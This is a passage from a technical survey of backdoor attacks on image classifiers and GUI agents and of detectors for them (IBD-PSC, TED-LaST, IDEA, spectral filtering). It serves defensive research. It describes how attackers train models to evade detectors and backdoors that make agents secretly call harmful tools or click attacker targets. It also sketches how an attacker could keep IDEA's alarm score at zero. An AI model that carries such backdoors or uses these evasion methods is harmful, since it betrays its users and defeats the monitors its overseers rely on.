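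In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) pointed out a weakness in this test. Pixel values have a maximum, so brightening can turn much of an image white and hide a white trigger, while a clean image that is already black and white hardly changes. In their experiments, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 54% to 94% of clean images from the attacker's target class and 19% to 29% of those from other classes. Its AUROC against WaNet was 0.672, compared with the 0.918 that Guo and colleagues reported without clean images.

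IBD-PSC, the alternative that Hou and colleagues propose, scales the model's parameters, which have no such ceiling. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through them and then multiply by a learned number γ and add another, β. IBD-PSC makes five altered copies of the model by increasing γ and β by half in some of the last layers, with one more layer in each successive copy. To decide where to start, it increases the number of layers until the altered model gets more than 60% of a small clean set wrong. It then calculates

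PSC(x) = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

where pⱼ is the probability that the jth altered model gives to the original model's label. A score above 0.9 marks the image as triggered. The altered models lose confidence in their labels for clean images but usually keep it for triggered ones.

On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of at least 0.972 against each of the seven attacks in the main comparison. It raised far fewer false alarms than SCALE-UP in most tests, but with a WaNet backdoor it still flagged 69% of clean images from the target class. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found that source-specific triggers could defeat it. Against SSDT, an attack whose trigger also varies from image to image, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.485.

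### Following an image through the layers

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) examines how the model arrived at its final output, whereas STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC judge an image by the output itself. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe TED in *TED-LaST*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper in which several of them introduced it.

A neural network turns an image into a new list of numbers at each layer, and images with similar lists are neighbours at that layer. Suppose that a model labels an image "cat". At each layer, TED ranks a set of clean images by their distance from this image and notes the position of the first cat. If the nearest neighbour is a cat, the rank is 1. If 39 other animals are nearer, the rank is 40. The ranks from all N layers form a vector:

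TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

In a five-layer network, a real cat might give the rank vector [3, 2, 1, 1, 1]. A dog with a trigger might give [40, 55, 30, 4, 1], because its internal representation is close to those of dogs in the early layers and becomes close to those of cats only near the end. The model could be equally confident that both are cats, so its output alone would not distinguish them. TED learns from clean images what rank vectors normally look like and flags outliers. It does not have to alter the image, but it needs access to the model's layers and a set of labelled clean images.

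TED's results depend heavily on how many clean images it has. With few clean images in a space of many dimensions, an image can be far from every clean image of a cat and still have one as its nearest neighbour. In tests by Le and colleagues on nine attacks on CIFAR-10, TED's average AUROC fell from 0.87 with twenty clean images per class to 0.69 with two. Their variant, TED++, gives an image the worst possible rank at any layer where it is unusually far from its nearest neighbour in the predicted class. TED++ had an average AUROC of 0.99 with twenty clean images per class and 0.95 with two.

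### How an attacker can remove the signal

An attacker who controls training can teach a model to respond normally to a detector's test. Gao and colleagues tried this against STRIP by adding randomly labelled blends of triggered images to the training data. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and the entropies STRIP measured for clean and triggered images became similar. However, both were always above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a defender could have noticed that something was wrong with the model.

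*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also removes that clue by adding terms to the training loss that make the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical and keep them close to their values before the attack. With these terms, clean accuracy was 97.36% and attack success 95.16%, compared with 99.12% and 99.97% without them.

Guo and colleagues trained a patch attack against SCALE-UP by adding a penalty whenever a brightened triggered image still received the attacker's label. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise greatly reduced the new backdoor's success rate, so a defender could add noise as a second measure. The attacker could then try including noise in training, much as a patch attack trained on shifted and resized images got past ShrinkPad.

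TeCo was harder to evade in some cases. Liu and colleagues added a loss term to make a model's predictions react to corruption in the same way for clean and triggered images. For a patch attack, the strongest version reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.576, but clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 51.1%, a drop any buyer would notice. For a faint trigger that differs from image to image, AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while clean accuracy fell by only three points and the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time. The same approach did not work on traffic signs or on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the dataset, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

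Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC against an attacker who trains the model to keep classifying clean images correctly when its parameters are scaled, so that clean images look as stable as triggered ones. The lowest AUROC in their main test was 0.819. They attribute this resistance to IBD-PSC choosing which layers to scale separately for each model, because the choice usually differs from the one the attacker trained against. An attacker who trained against many possible choices might do better.

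### Attacks that only poison the data

An attacker who can only supply training data can still weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. One method is to keep the correct labels on some triggered training images. Another is to put only part of the trigger, or a fainter version, in the training images and use the full trigger later. Mo and colleagues found that the first method was enough to defeat STRIP. Against a plain patch on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an F1 score of 97.3%, which combines the share of flagged images that are triggered with the share of triggered images that are flagged. Adding correctly labelled triggered images to the training data lowered the score to 7.9%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

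Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch combine both methods. Adap-Blend uses a faint overlay, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. Mo and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images from each dataset, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, traffic signs | Adap-Patch, traffic signs |
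|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 8.2% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| TeCo | 64.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| TED | 69.4% | 79.3% | 95.4% | 60.1% |
| TED-LaST | 93.7% | 92.9% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

For Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, these scores and the accompanying precision figures imply that STRIP detected about 4% of triggered images, TeCo 50%, TED 57% and TED-LaST 93%. If errors were independent, a 5% false-positive rate per step would interrupt more than half of clean fifteen-step tasks.

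TeCo's scores are much lower here than in the original paper, only partly because of the adaptive attacks. Even against a plain patch on CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues measured an F1 of 29.1%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported about 92%. Liu and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F1, which a defender could find only by knowing which images were triggered. The two studies also used different networks.

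Le and colleagues tested SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, which Mo and colleagues did not. Against Adap-Blend, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.755 on CIFAR-10 and 0.598 on traffic signs. Against Adap-Patch, it was 0.796 and 0.890, respectively. IBD-PSC scored between 0.859 and 0.971 in the same four tests. But a good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Against Adap-Blend on traffic signs, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.864 but an F1 of only 9.4%.

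The two groups got very different results for STRIP. Le and colleagues measured an F1 of 81.9% against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, ten times the score in the table. They used a different network, and their version of the attack succeeded 86.9% of the time, but neither fact clearly explains the gap. Either result may be a poor guide to how well STRIP would work on a different model.

### What TED-LaST changes

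Mo and colleagues identify two reasons for TED's lower scores. TED learns one model of normal behaviour for all classes, so a triggered image can pass by resembling a clean image of any class. It also gives every layer equal weight, so ordinary variation at most layers can hide a small difference at a few layers that would reveal the trigger.

TED-LaST trains a separate outlier detector for each class. If the model predicts "cat", TED-LaST compares the image's ranks only with those of clean images that the model also labels "cat". A triggered dog usually moves further through the ranks than a real cat does, and Mo and colleagues measure this movement by adding up the changes between layers:

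CTD(x) = Σₗ |Kₗ₊₁(x) − Kₗ(x)|

In the invented examples above, the total is 2 for the cat and 15 + 25 + 26 + 3 = 69 for the triggered dog. Triggered images tended to have higher totals than clean images of the target class in all six attack scenarios that the paper plots. The paper uses the total to explain the method, but the detector works on the full set of ranks.

TED-LaST also multiplies each rank by a weight for that layer and the predicted class:

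TED*(x) = [w₁K₁(x), w₂K₂(x), …, w_N K_N(x)]

TED-LaST computes the weights from modularity, a measure of how much more often members of a group are neighbours than chance would predict. It rescales the values so that the layer where the class stands out most has a weight of 1 and the layer where it stands out least has a weight of 0.

TED-LaST improves on TED greatly in some settings and negligibly in others. Mo and colleagues also tested attacks in which a single trigger causes different wrong predictions, depending on the image's original class and sometimes on the trigger's strength. Across eight such attacks on CIFAR-10, F1 ranged from 58.7% to 93.9% for TED and from 85.6% to 95.5% for TED-LaST, while TeCo never exceeded 4.9%. On traffic signs, TED already scored at least 95.1% against the same kinds of attack, and TED-LaST added about two points at most. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet,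 TED-LaST scored between 87.1% and 98.1% in twelve attack settings.

### Attacks that TED-LaST has not faced

Almost all the attackers that Mo and colleagues simulated only poisoned the data. The exception was SSDT, whose attacker also controls the training. TED-LaST separated SSDT's triggered images from clean ones perfectly on CIFAR-10. But none of the simulated attackers trained a model specifically to lower TED-LaST's score, as Guo and colleagues did with SCALE-UP's. Such an attacker could try to make triggered images follow the target class's normal path at every layer.

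There is some reason to think an attacker would find it difficult to make a triggered image follow the same path through the network's layers as a clean one. A dog image with a trigger still looks mostly like a dog when it enters the network, but its representation has to end up near those of cats. Le and colleagues go further and argue that a poisoned image's path inherently differs from a clean one's. But early layers do not separate classes neatly, so clean cat images can also start out near images of other animals. The measured differences come from attackers who were not trying to match the whole path, so they don't show how small a determined attacker could make them.

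Mo and colleagues also did not test warps such as WaNet, clean-label attacks, or backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing the weights. Weight changes are worth testing because the original TED performed poorly in most settings against the attack in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025). Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this attack creates a backdoor by choosing how to round them. TED-LaST might do better, but nobody has reported testing it against this attack.

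The clean data that TED-LaST requires would also limit its use. Mo and colleagues gave it 200 clean images per class, or 8,600 for the 43 kinds of traffic sign. It also requires the model's predicted class, but a GUI agent's click does not belong to a fixed set of classes.

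## Detecting a hijacked step in a GUI agent

A classifier's predictions are easy to compare because they come from a fixed list of labels, but a GUI agent produces text such as "click (540, 1210)" or "type running shoes". Two clicks a few pixels apart may land on the same button or on different ones, so the defender has to decide what counts as the same answer. The attacker's target can also change with every screen, as in the grounding attack by Ye and colleagues, where the agent clicks wherever the patch is.

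An answer that stays the same when the image is altered is also weaker evidence of a backdoor in an agent than in a classifier. If the user asks for the search box, an agent without a backdoor should tap the same spot whether the screenshot is bright, dark or slightly blurred.

Kou and colleagues adapted several detectors designed for classifiers to phone agents, set each threshold to flag about 1% of clean steps, and tested them on five kinds of backdoor. TeCo, which reruns the model on corrupted images, caught at most 0.6% of hijacked steps for any backdoor. IBD-PSC, which scales the model's parameters, caught at most 2.6%. In a separate test, STRIP blended each screenshot with others and measured how uncertain the agent was about the type of action. It caught 93.7% of triggered steps when a patch always caused the same click, but at most 16.9% for any other backdoor. They also asked the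 suspect agent whether the screenshot or its proposed action looked suspicious, which caught 48.1% of the banner triggers and at most 2.8% of any other kind.

### Testing what controls the click

IDEA, Kou and colleagues' detector, relies on the fact that an instruction should determine what a normal agent does. If the user asks for the settings button instead of the search box, the agent's internal state and its click should both change. When a trigger has hijacked the step, changing the instruction may have unusually little effect, or removing one part of the screen may have an unusually large one. IDEA measures both effects before the agent acts. The defender needs the model's weights and several hundred clean steps, but no example of the trigger.

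IDEA reads the agent's state h at a single point, the last layer's output just before the first token of the action. For a model with 3 billion parameters, h is a list of 2,048 numbers. From clean steps, the defender estimates the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers normally vary together, and rescales each state:

z(h) = Σ^(−1/2) · (h − μ)

Distances between rescaled states are then in units of the normal variation between clean steps. For a new step with state h₀, IDEA proceeds as follows:

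1. **Gate.** It measures how far h₀ is from the clean mean. If the distance is below a threshold that about 95% of clean steps fall under, the check ends without an alarm. In the experiments, about 5% of clean steps and 98% to 100% of triggered ones passed through the gate to the full audit.
2. **Change the instruction.** It picks up to four other text elements on the screen and writes an instruction for each, such as "Click on the 'Cart' element". It discards any instruction that fails to make the agent at least as likely to click the named element as before. S is the median distance that the remaining instructions move the state.
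3. **Remove parts of the screen.** It selects four regions that seem to influence the action, using the phone's own list of screen elements, text recognition, the model's gradients and a coarse grid. It replaces the visual tokens of each region in turn with tokens from a blurred screenshot. E is the largest distance that any replacement moves the state.

A large E alone doesn't prove anything, because both E and S tend to be larger on unusual screens. IDEA therefore compares them with their usual values on clean steps that are equally far from the mean. With n₀ = ‖z(h₀)‖ as that distance, the defender fits two straight lines to clean data:

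log(E + c) = a₁ + b₁ · log(n₀ + c) + σ₁ · u

log(S + c) = a₂ + b₂ · log(n₀ + c) − σ₂ · v

Here c is a small positive constant, a and b set the position and slope of each line, and σ is the typical scatter of clean steps around it. The excess evidence u is the number of standard deviations by which E exceeds its usual value. The intent deficit v is the number by which S falls short. The final score is

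ρ = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

In one recorded step with a patch trigger, u was 4.40 and v was 5.54, so the score was √(19.4 + 30.7) = 7.07, far above that run's alarm threshold of 0.64. In a step with a full-screen overlay, u was 5.00 but v was −1.73, because changing the instruction moved the state more than usual. The formula counts negative values as zero, so the score was still 5.00. Adding u and v would let a normal response to instructions cancel the evidence from the screen. When Kou and colleagues added them, detection of overlays fell from 89.8% to 48.5%.

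The IDEA paper also proves a result about action probabilities that helps explain why the two tests should work. Suppose the backdoored agent takes the attacker's action with probability at least 1 − ε under every valid instruction, and removing the trigger's region reduces that probability to at most p. Switching to another valid instruction then shifts the action's log-probability by at most log(1/(1 − ε)), while removing the region lowers it by at least log((1 − ε)/p). With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.03, these bounds are 0.01 and 3.5. The proof does not cover the detector itself, because IDEA measures internal states rather than probabilities.

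### Setting the alarm threshold

The defender divides the clean steps into three groups so that no app appears in more than one. The defender computes μ and Σ from the first group, sets the gate threshold and the two lines using the second, and sets the alarm threshold using the third. For a target false-positive rate α and n steps in the third group, the alarm threshold is the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the lowest in that group. With 300 steps and a 1% target, this is the 298th lowest score, so only two of the 300 steps score higher.

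This procedure, called split-conformal calibration, guarantees a false-positive rate of at most α if future clean steps resemble the calibration steps. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Kou and colleagues repeated the division twenty times. The overall rate was 0.6% to 0.8%, but in the worst single case IDEA flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%.

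When the score exceeds the threshold, IDEA passes the proposed action to a person, along with the region that had the largest effect. It does not ask the agent for a new action, because a backdoored model could repeat the same mistake.

### Results on five triggers

Kou and colleagues built five backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, by poisoning 10% of the training steps. All the steps came from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. The backdoored models chose the correct action on 85.6% to 86.8% of clean steps, compared with 85.8% for a version without a backdoor. Each attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

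The evaluation compared IDEA with thirteen other detectors. The table includes the two with the best averages, both of which look only for unusual internal states. The PCA residual measures how much of a state lies outside the 64 main directions in which clean states vary. Mahalanobis distance, which IDEA uses as its gate, is applied here with a stricter threshold. The figures are the share of hijacked steps detected at a 1% target false-positive rate.

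| Trigger | Attacker's action | IDEA | PCA residual | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: icon in the bottom-right corner | Click a fixed point | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Popup: banner | Click the banner | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Grounding: icon in a random place | Click the icon | 96.2% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| TypeText: same icon as Patch | Type the attacker's text | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
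| Adaptive-Blend: faint icons across the screen | Click a chosen point | 89.8% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Mean | | 97.2% | 89.4% | 88.4% |

For three of the triggers, a defender could skip the audit, use the simple distance, and get almost identical results. IDEA's advantage comes almost entirely from the grounding attack, where the agent's state looks fairly normal but responds too little to a new instruction. The intent deficit v alone detected 96.5% of those steps, while the excess evidence u alone detected 43.5%.

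IDEA did less well at a stricter target false-positive rate of 0.5%. It caught 70.2% of the grounding steps and 56.9% of the overlay steps, while Mahalanobis distance caught 71.3% of the overlay steps. IDEA's detection rate also depends on the amount of calibration data. At the 1% target, it caught 89.8% of the overlay steps with about 600 clean steps to set the lines and thresholds, but 71.5% with 200.

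Kou and colleagues chose the scoring formula after seeing results on these five attacks, so they also tested it on two backdoored models they had set aside. One used a new full-screen overlay of random noise. IDEA caught 97.5% of its hijacked steps, and Mahalanobis distance caught 99.8%. The other was a larger agent, OS-Atlas-Base-7B, backdoored with the grounding attack. IDEA caught 88.3% of its hijacked steps, and Mahalanobis distance caught 30.1%. An earlier version of IDEA, based on the ratio of E to S, caught 94.8% on the larger agent but only 22.8% on the noise overlay. IDEA was the only detector they reported that did well on both models, though it was not the best on either.

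In the main experiment, the triggered screenshots came from tasks in the agents' training data and the clean test screenshots did not, so a detector might respond partly to that difference. The control tests suggest that the difference had little effect, since IDEA rated triggered screenshots no more suspicious than clean ones when the agent had no backdoor for that trigger.

### Delays and false alarms

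IDEA adds little delay because most clean steps stop at the gate. The agent took about 0.65 seconds per step on its own and 0.67 to 0.68 seconds on a typical clean step with IDEA. The average overhead was 9% to 10%. A fully audited step took about 1.4 seconds, whereas TeCo took 13 to 15 seconds per step because it reran the agent on up to 25 corrupted screenshots.

False alarms may be a bigger nuisance than the delay. Suppose IDEA wrongly flags 0.7% of clean steps, the middle of the range that Kou and colleagues measured. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-step task is

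1 − (1 − 0.007)²⁰ ≈ 13%

A person would have to intervene in about one clean task in eight. If a trigger appeared once in 10,000 steps, there would be about 70 false alarms for each real one, and an operator might start approving flagged steps without looking.

The region that IDEA returns should help the operator decide. When an alarm was correct, the region's centre was inside the trigger 99.3% of the time for banners, 91.0% for the grounding attack and 86.2% for the fixed patch. The region was much less useful for TypeText, at only 49.4%.

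The errors are also unlikely to be independent. All of IDEA's false alarms fall on the roughly 5% of clean steps that pass the gate, and it flags about one in seven of those. A user whose work involves many unusual screens could therefore get far more alarms than average. IDEA flagged 0.2% to 0.8% of clean steps from apps absent from the agents' training data, no more than for familiar apps. Harmless alterations such as inverted colours did not raise the rate either, but none of them made the agent's state more unusual by the gate's measure.

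### Overlays with no region to remove

A full-screen overlay is difficult for IDEA to detect because blurring one region leaves the rest of the trigger in place. Kou and colleagues made the test harder by training the Adaptive-Blend agent to obey new instructions even when the overlay was present. (This agent is unrelated to an older classifier attack with nearly the same name.) Only 19% of the agent's hijacked steps showed an intent deficit. IDEA still detected most of the hijacked steps, because removing a region changed the agent's state more than it would on a comparable clean step.

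Mahalanobis distance performed equally well on this trigger, so Kou and colleagues claim no advantage for IDEA there. Testing all sixteen cells of a four-by-four grid raised detection of the overlay from 89.8% to 96.9%, but lowered detection of the grounding attack from 96.2% to 90.6%. Because the overlay covers the whole screen, the region returned with an alarm is arbitrary and doesn't help an operator.

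### Pop-ups that mislead an agent without a backdoor

An ordinary pop-up can also override the user's instruction. In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues found that whether injected content misleads an agent depends largely on its message and hardly at all on its position, size or colour. IDEA might therefore raise an alarm when a clean agent is misled by a persuasive banner.

The control tests provide little evidence about whether IDEA can detect when a trigger misleads an agent without a backdoor. Kou and colleagues showed three of their triggers to such an agent, and IDEA flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of the steps, close to its normal false-positive rate. But the agent took the attacker's action on at most 6 of 1,000 steps in each test, so there were few cases to detect. Kou and colleagues did not show the agent the banner trigger, the one most likely to mislead it.

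In another control, the grounding agent was shown the TypeText trigger, which uses the same icon. The agent clicked the icon on 89.9% of steps, and IDEA raised an alarm on 89.6%. IDEA therefore detects whether something on the screen has taken over the agent, but cannot identify who put it there or why.

In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) propose a defence for agents that have no backdoor. They increase the weights in some of the model's middle layers, both in the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, and in the blocks that then process each token separately. For Qwen2-VL-7B, they multiply the weights in layers 7 to 18 by 1.1. This increases attention scores by roughly 21%, because each score depends on two of the enlarged sets of weights (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

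The researchers found which layers to amplify by trial and error. Attention during correct and incorrect answers differed most in layers 21 to 26, but amplifying those layers made the agent worse at handling pop-ups. They then started with all 28 layers and narrowed the range, keeping the layers whose amplification made the agent close more pop-ups. Both kinds of block have to be amplified together. In one test, the agent closed 8.05% of pop-ups with no defence, 84.80% with both kinds amplified, and less than 1% with only one kind amplified.

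In the main comparison, the share of pop-ups that Qwen2-VL-7B closed rose from 18.9% to 66.4% when the pop-up's text was unrelated to the user's request, and from 14.8% to 68.3% when it was related. Any action other than closing the pop-up counted as a failure, even a click elsewhere on the screen, so the agent did not necessarily obey every pop-up it failed to close.

Yan and colleagues found that a prompt warning the agent about suspicious elements and telling it to reason step by step worked better than the new weights. With the prompt, the agent closed 96.3% of unrelated pop-ups and 92.7% of related ones. Combining the prompt with LaSM raised these figures to 100% and 99.8%. LaSM's benefit varied between models. For MAI-UI-8B, a newer agent, it raised the share of pop-ups closed only from 15.17% to 29.86%. In multi-step phone tasks with pop-ups, LaSM raised the share of tasks completed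 from 18.75% to only 30.36%.

Yan and colleagues did not test LaSM on backdoored agents. A trigger trained into the weights may not depend on the same layers as a persuasive banner, and amplifying a layer could strengthen the backdoor as well as the user's instruction.

### Malicious actions that fit the screen

A separate language model can also check whether an agent's proposed action makes sense. *AdapAction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to pass this check. The trigger causes the agent to choose a harmful action that suits the current screen and the user's request, whereas older attacks always cause the same action. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on two sets of phone tasks.

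The language model judged whether each action matched the instruction, fitted the screen and was safe. It caught nearly all the fixed actions. Kou and colleagues report that the same kind of defence caught only 38% of AdapAction's targets and wrongly flagged 28% of clean cases. If 28% were the false-alarm rate for each step, and errors were independent, more than 99% of clean 20-step tasks would have at least one false alarm.

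A plausible target alone does not defeat IDEA, because IDEA does not check whether an action looks reasonable. It also performed well against the grounding attack, even though that attack's target changes with every screen. AdapAction could be harder to detect because its target also depends on the user's instruction. Changing the instruction might move the agent's state by a normal amount, so that IDEA would have only the excess evidence to detect the trigger. Kou and colleagues discuss AdapAction but did not test IDEA against it.

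### A backdoor that wastes time

In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reason at great length whenever a pop-up notification appeared, while still trying to take the correct action. On web screens, the pop-up made responses 358.5% longer and increased response time by 66.9%. Response time rose more on desktop and Android screens, by 143.1% and 191.2%. In a test on a real website, the agent took 15.47 seconds to buy a train ticket when the pop-up appeared and 8.98 seconds when it did not.

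The attack sometimes changed the agent's action. With the trigger present, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 49.3% on web screens and from 38.4% to 36.2% on Android screens, but rose slightly on desktop screens, from 33.2% to 34.9%. A user might notice more mistakes on the web, but on a phone they would mainly notice the delay.

Checking the final click cannot reveal a backdoor that makes the agent reason for longer but still click correctly. IDEA might detect an unusual internal state, but if the user's instruction still controls the action, there is no obvious reason for either of its tests to fail. By the time an alarm was raised just before the click, the agent would already have spent the extra time reasoning.

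The defences Li and colleagues tried had little effect. Filtering the image left responses to triggered screens about 357% longer than normal, and compressing it as a JPEG reduced the increase to 325.7%. Retraining on clean data helped most, but the increase was still 275.4%.

Limiting the response length is a more direct remedy. Lowering the limit from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens reduced the increase in response time on web screens from 66.9% to 49.2%. A limit closer to the agent's normal response length would probably help more, since its responses averaged 158 tokens without the trigger and 722 with it. But a lower limit could also cut off the agent's reasoning on a difficult task.

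### Triggers that depend on the task so far

*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentGhost, a backdoor that activates only when two conditions are met. The user's request must contain a certain phrase or goal, and a certain event must have occurred during the task, such as a scroll, a pop-up or progress past a certain point. The agent then secretly calls a harmful tool before finishing the user's task as normal. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on OS-Atlas-Base-7B.

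IDEA could easily miss some of these triggers. Replacing the user's request with "Click on the 'Cart' element" removes the phrase that the backdoor needs, so the agent's state may change as much as it does on a clean step. If the other condition is an earlier scroll, the current screen has no trigger region to remove. Kou and colleagues designed IDEA for visual triggers and did not test it on AgentGhost.

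Cheng and colleagues developed their own defence, which they call self-reflection. Despite the name, the agent does not review its actions while it works. The defence retrains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Using 20% of the clean training examples, they paired each correct action A₊ with a randomly chosen wrong action A₋. The training increases

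log sigmoid(β · [r(A₊) − r(A₋)]), where r(A) = log(probability of A now ÷ probability of A before retraining)

The sigmoid function converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. Training rewards the model for making the correct action more likely, relative to the wrong one, than it was at the start. The defender needs no examples of the trigger or of the harmful tool call.

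On AITZ, a set of recorded phone tasks, the share of triggered steps on which the agent took exactly the attacker's action fell from 100% to 22.1%, the figure Cheng and colleagues highlight. An exact match requires the same type of action and the same details, such as the path of a folder. The type of action still matched the attacker's on 87.5% of triggered steps, so on about 65% the agent called the attacker's tool with different details. Such a call could fail or delete the wrong folder.

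Ordinary retraining on 20% of the clean examples, without the wrong actions, left the exact-match rate at 80.6% but reduced the action-type match rate further, to 80.8%. Neither method would make the agent safe to use. Self-reflection lowered the exact-match rate on clean tasks only slightly, from 72.3% to 71.4%. A simple rule that blocks unexpected tool calls might work better against this particular attack, because the harmful calls are unlike the taps and typing that the user's task requires.

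### What IDEA has yet to face

Kou and colleagues ran all five main attacks on one small model with recorded Android screens. They also tried the patch trigger on three larger agents, but that evaluation was less strict because calibration and test steps could come from the same tasks. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, IDEA caught 92.1% of hijacked steps and wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean ones, while Mahalanobis distance caught all the hijacked steps and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. All these agents derive from the Qwen family, so the results may not carry over to other models. Customers of a hosted agent cannot use IDEA as it stands because they do not have the model's weights. Kou and colleagues suggest approximating the two tests with extra queries, which would be slower and less precise.

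To get past the score, an attacker who knows it would have to keep both u and v at zero or less. The agent would have to respond normally to a new instruction while carrying out the harmful action, and no single region of the screen could have an unusually large effect. The attacker could also avoid detection by keeping the agent's internal state close enough to normal that the check stops at the gate. The Adaptive-Blend agent learned to respond to new instructions, but its training did not include the score or try to reduce the effect of individual regions. Kou and colleagues did not train an agent to do both, and they do not claim that IDEA would withstand such an attack.

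## Finding poisoned examples in training data

A developer who holds the training data can try to delete the poisoned examples before a backdoor reaches any user. Checking the data by eye rarely works, because a dataset may contain many thousands of images and a clean-label attack leaves no wrong labels to notice. Most filters therefore use anomaly detection. They convert each example into a few numbers and delete the examples whose numbers are unusual compared with the rest.

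A good filter deletes most of the poisoned examples (high recall) and few of the clean ones. Many papers report precision, the share of deleted examples that were poisoned, instead of the share of clean data lost. If 10% of the data is poisoned, a filter with 100% recall and 50% precision deletes one clean example for every poisoned one, or about 11% of the clean data.

Many filters start by training a model on the suspect data. That model learns the backdoor, and the developer uses the backdoor's effects inside the model to find the poisoned examples. The developer then discards this model and trains a second one on the remaining data.

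### Latent separability and activation clustering

Before a classifier picks a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers, called its latent representation. According to *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a family of filters assumes that after training on poisoned data, the representations of clean and poisoned examples in the target class form two separate groups, while those in every other class form only one. The paper confirms that this happens with a range of older attacks on CIFAR-10.

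Qi and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. A trigger has to override everything else in the picture, so the model may learn an unusually strong internal signal for it. The model may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to how it recognises ordinary members of the class.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a way to filter poisoned examples out of training data. For each class, the defender records the output of the last hidden layer for every example, reduces it to fewer dimensions, and uses the k-means algorithm to divide the examples into two groups. But as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether the groups are suspiciously distinct. One way to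 measure this is the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other.

The silhouette score can be misleading. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of only clean images scored as high as sets that included triggered ones. However, the triggers in that test exploited weaknesses in normally trained models, so no poisoned training had separated the triggered images from the clean ones.

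### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example by how far it lies from the class average in one particular direction. If rᵢ is the representation of example i and r̄ is the mean for its class, the score is

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where v is the top singular vector of the centred representations, the direction in which they vary most. A group of poisoned examples far from the rest tends to pull v towards itself. Real representations have many dimensions, but five invented examples with two dimensions each show the calculation. Their mean is (3, 2).

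| Example | Representation | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squared horizontal distances add up to 22 and the vertical ones to 2, so v is the horizontal direction (1, 0). The filter then deletes the highest-scoring examples from each class, removing 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned. If the defender sets that limit at one and rounds 1.5 up to two, the filter deletes the poisoned example and the clean one at (1, 2).

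On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the trigger caused errors less than 1% more often than in a network trained on clean data. With a limit of 250, the rule deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, including at least 3,500 clean images in total, or 7% of the clean data. The filter failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, so it depends on the trained model to amplify the trigger.

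They also prove a condition under which the score separates the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, σ² an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and D the distance between the groups' means. Separation is guaranteed, apart from a small share of errors, if

D² ≥ 6σ² / ε

D must be at least 11 times σ when 5% of the class is poisoned, and over 24 times σ when 1% is. The constant 6 is not the smallest possible, but the formula shows why a few poisoned examples can be harder to find than many.

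Filtering can also fail when the trigger is hidden. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images are correctly labelled and don't show the trigger. When the researchers ran the spectral filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, it flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, even though the search was limited to the class that contained them.

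*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many devices train together, still uses the spectral score, but without the square, to select suspicious images on each device. The score's sign therefore depends on which way v points. The poisoned example above would score 4 if v is (1, 0) and −4 if v is (−1, 0), although both vectors lie along the same line.

### Attention entropy in vision-language models

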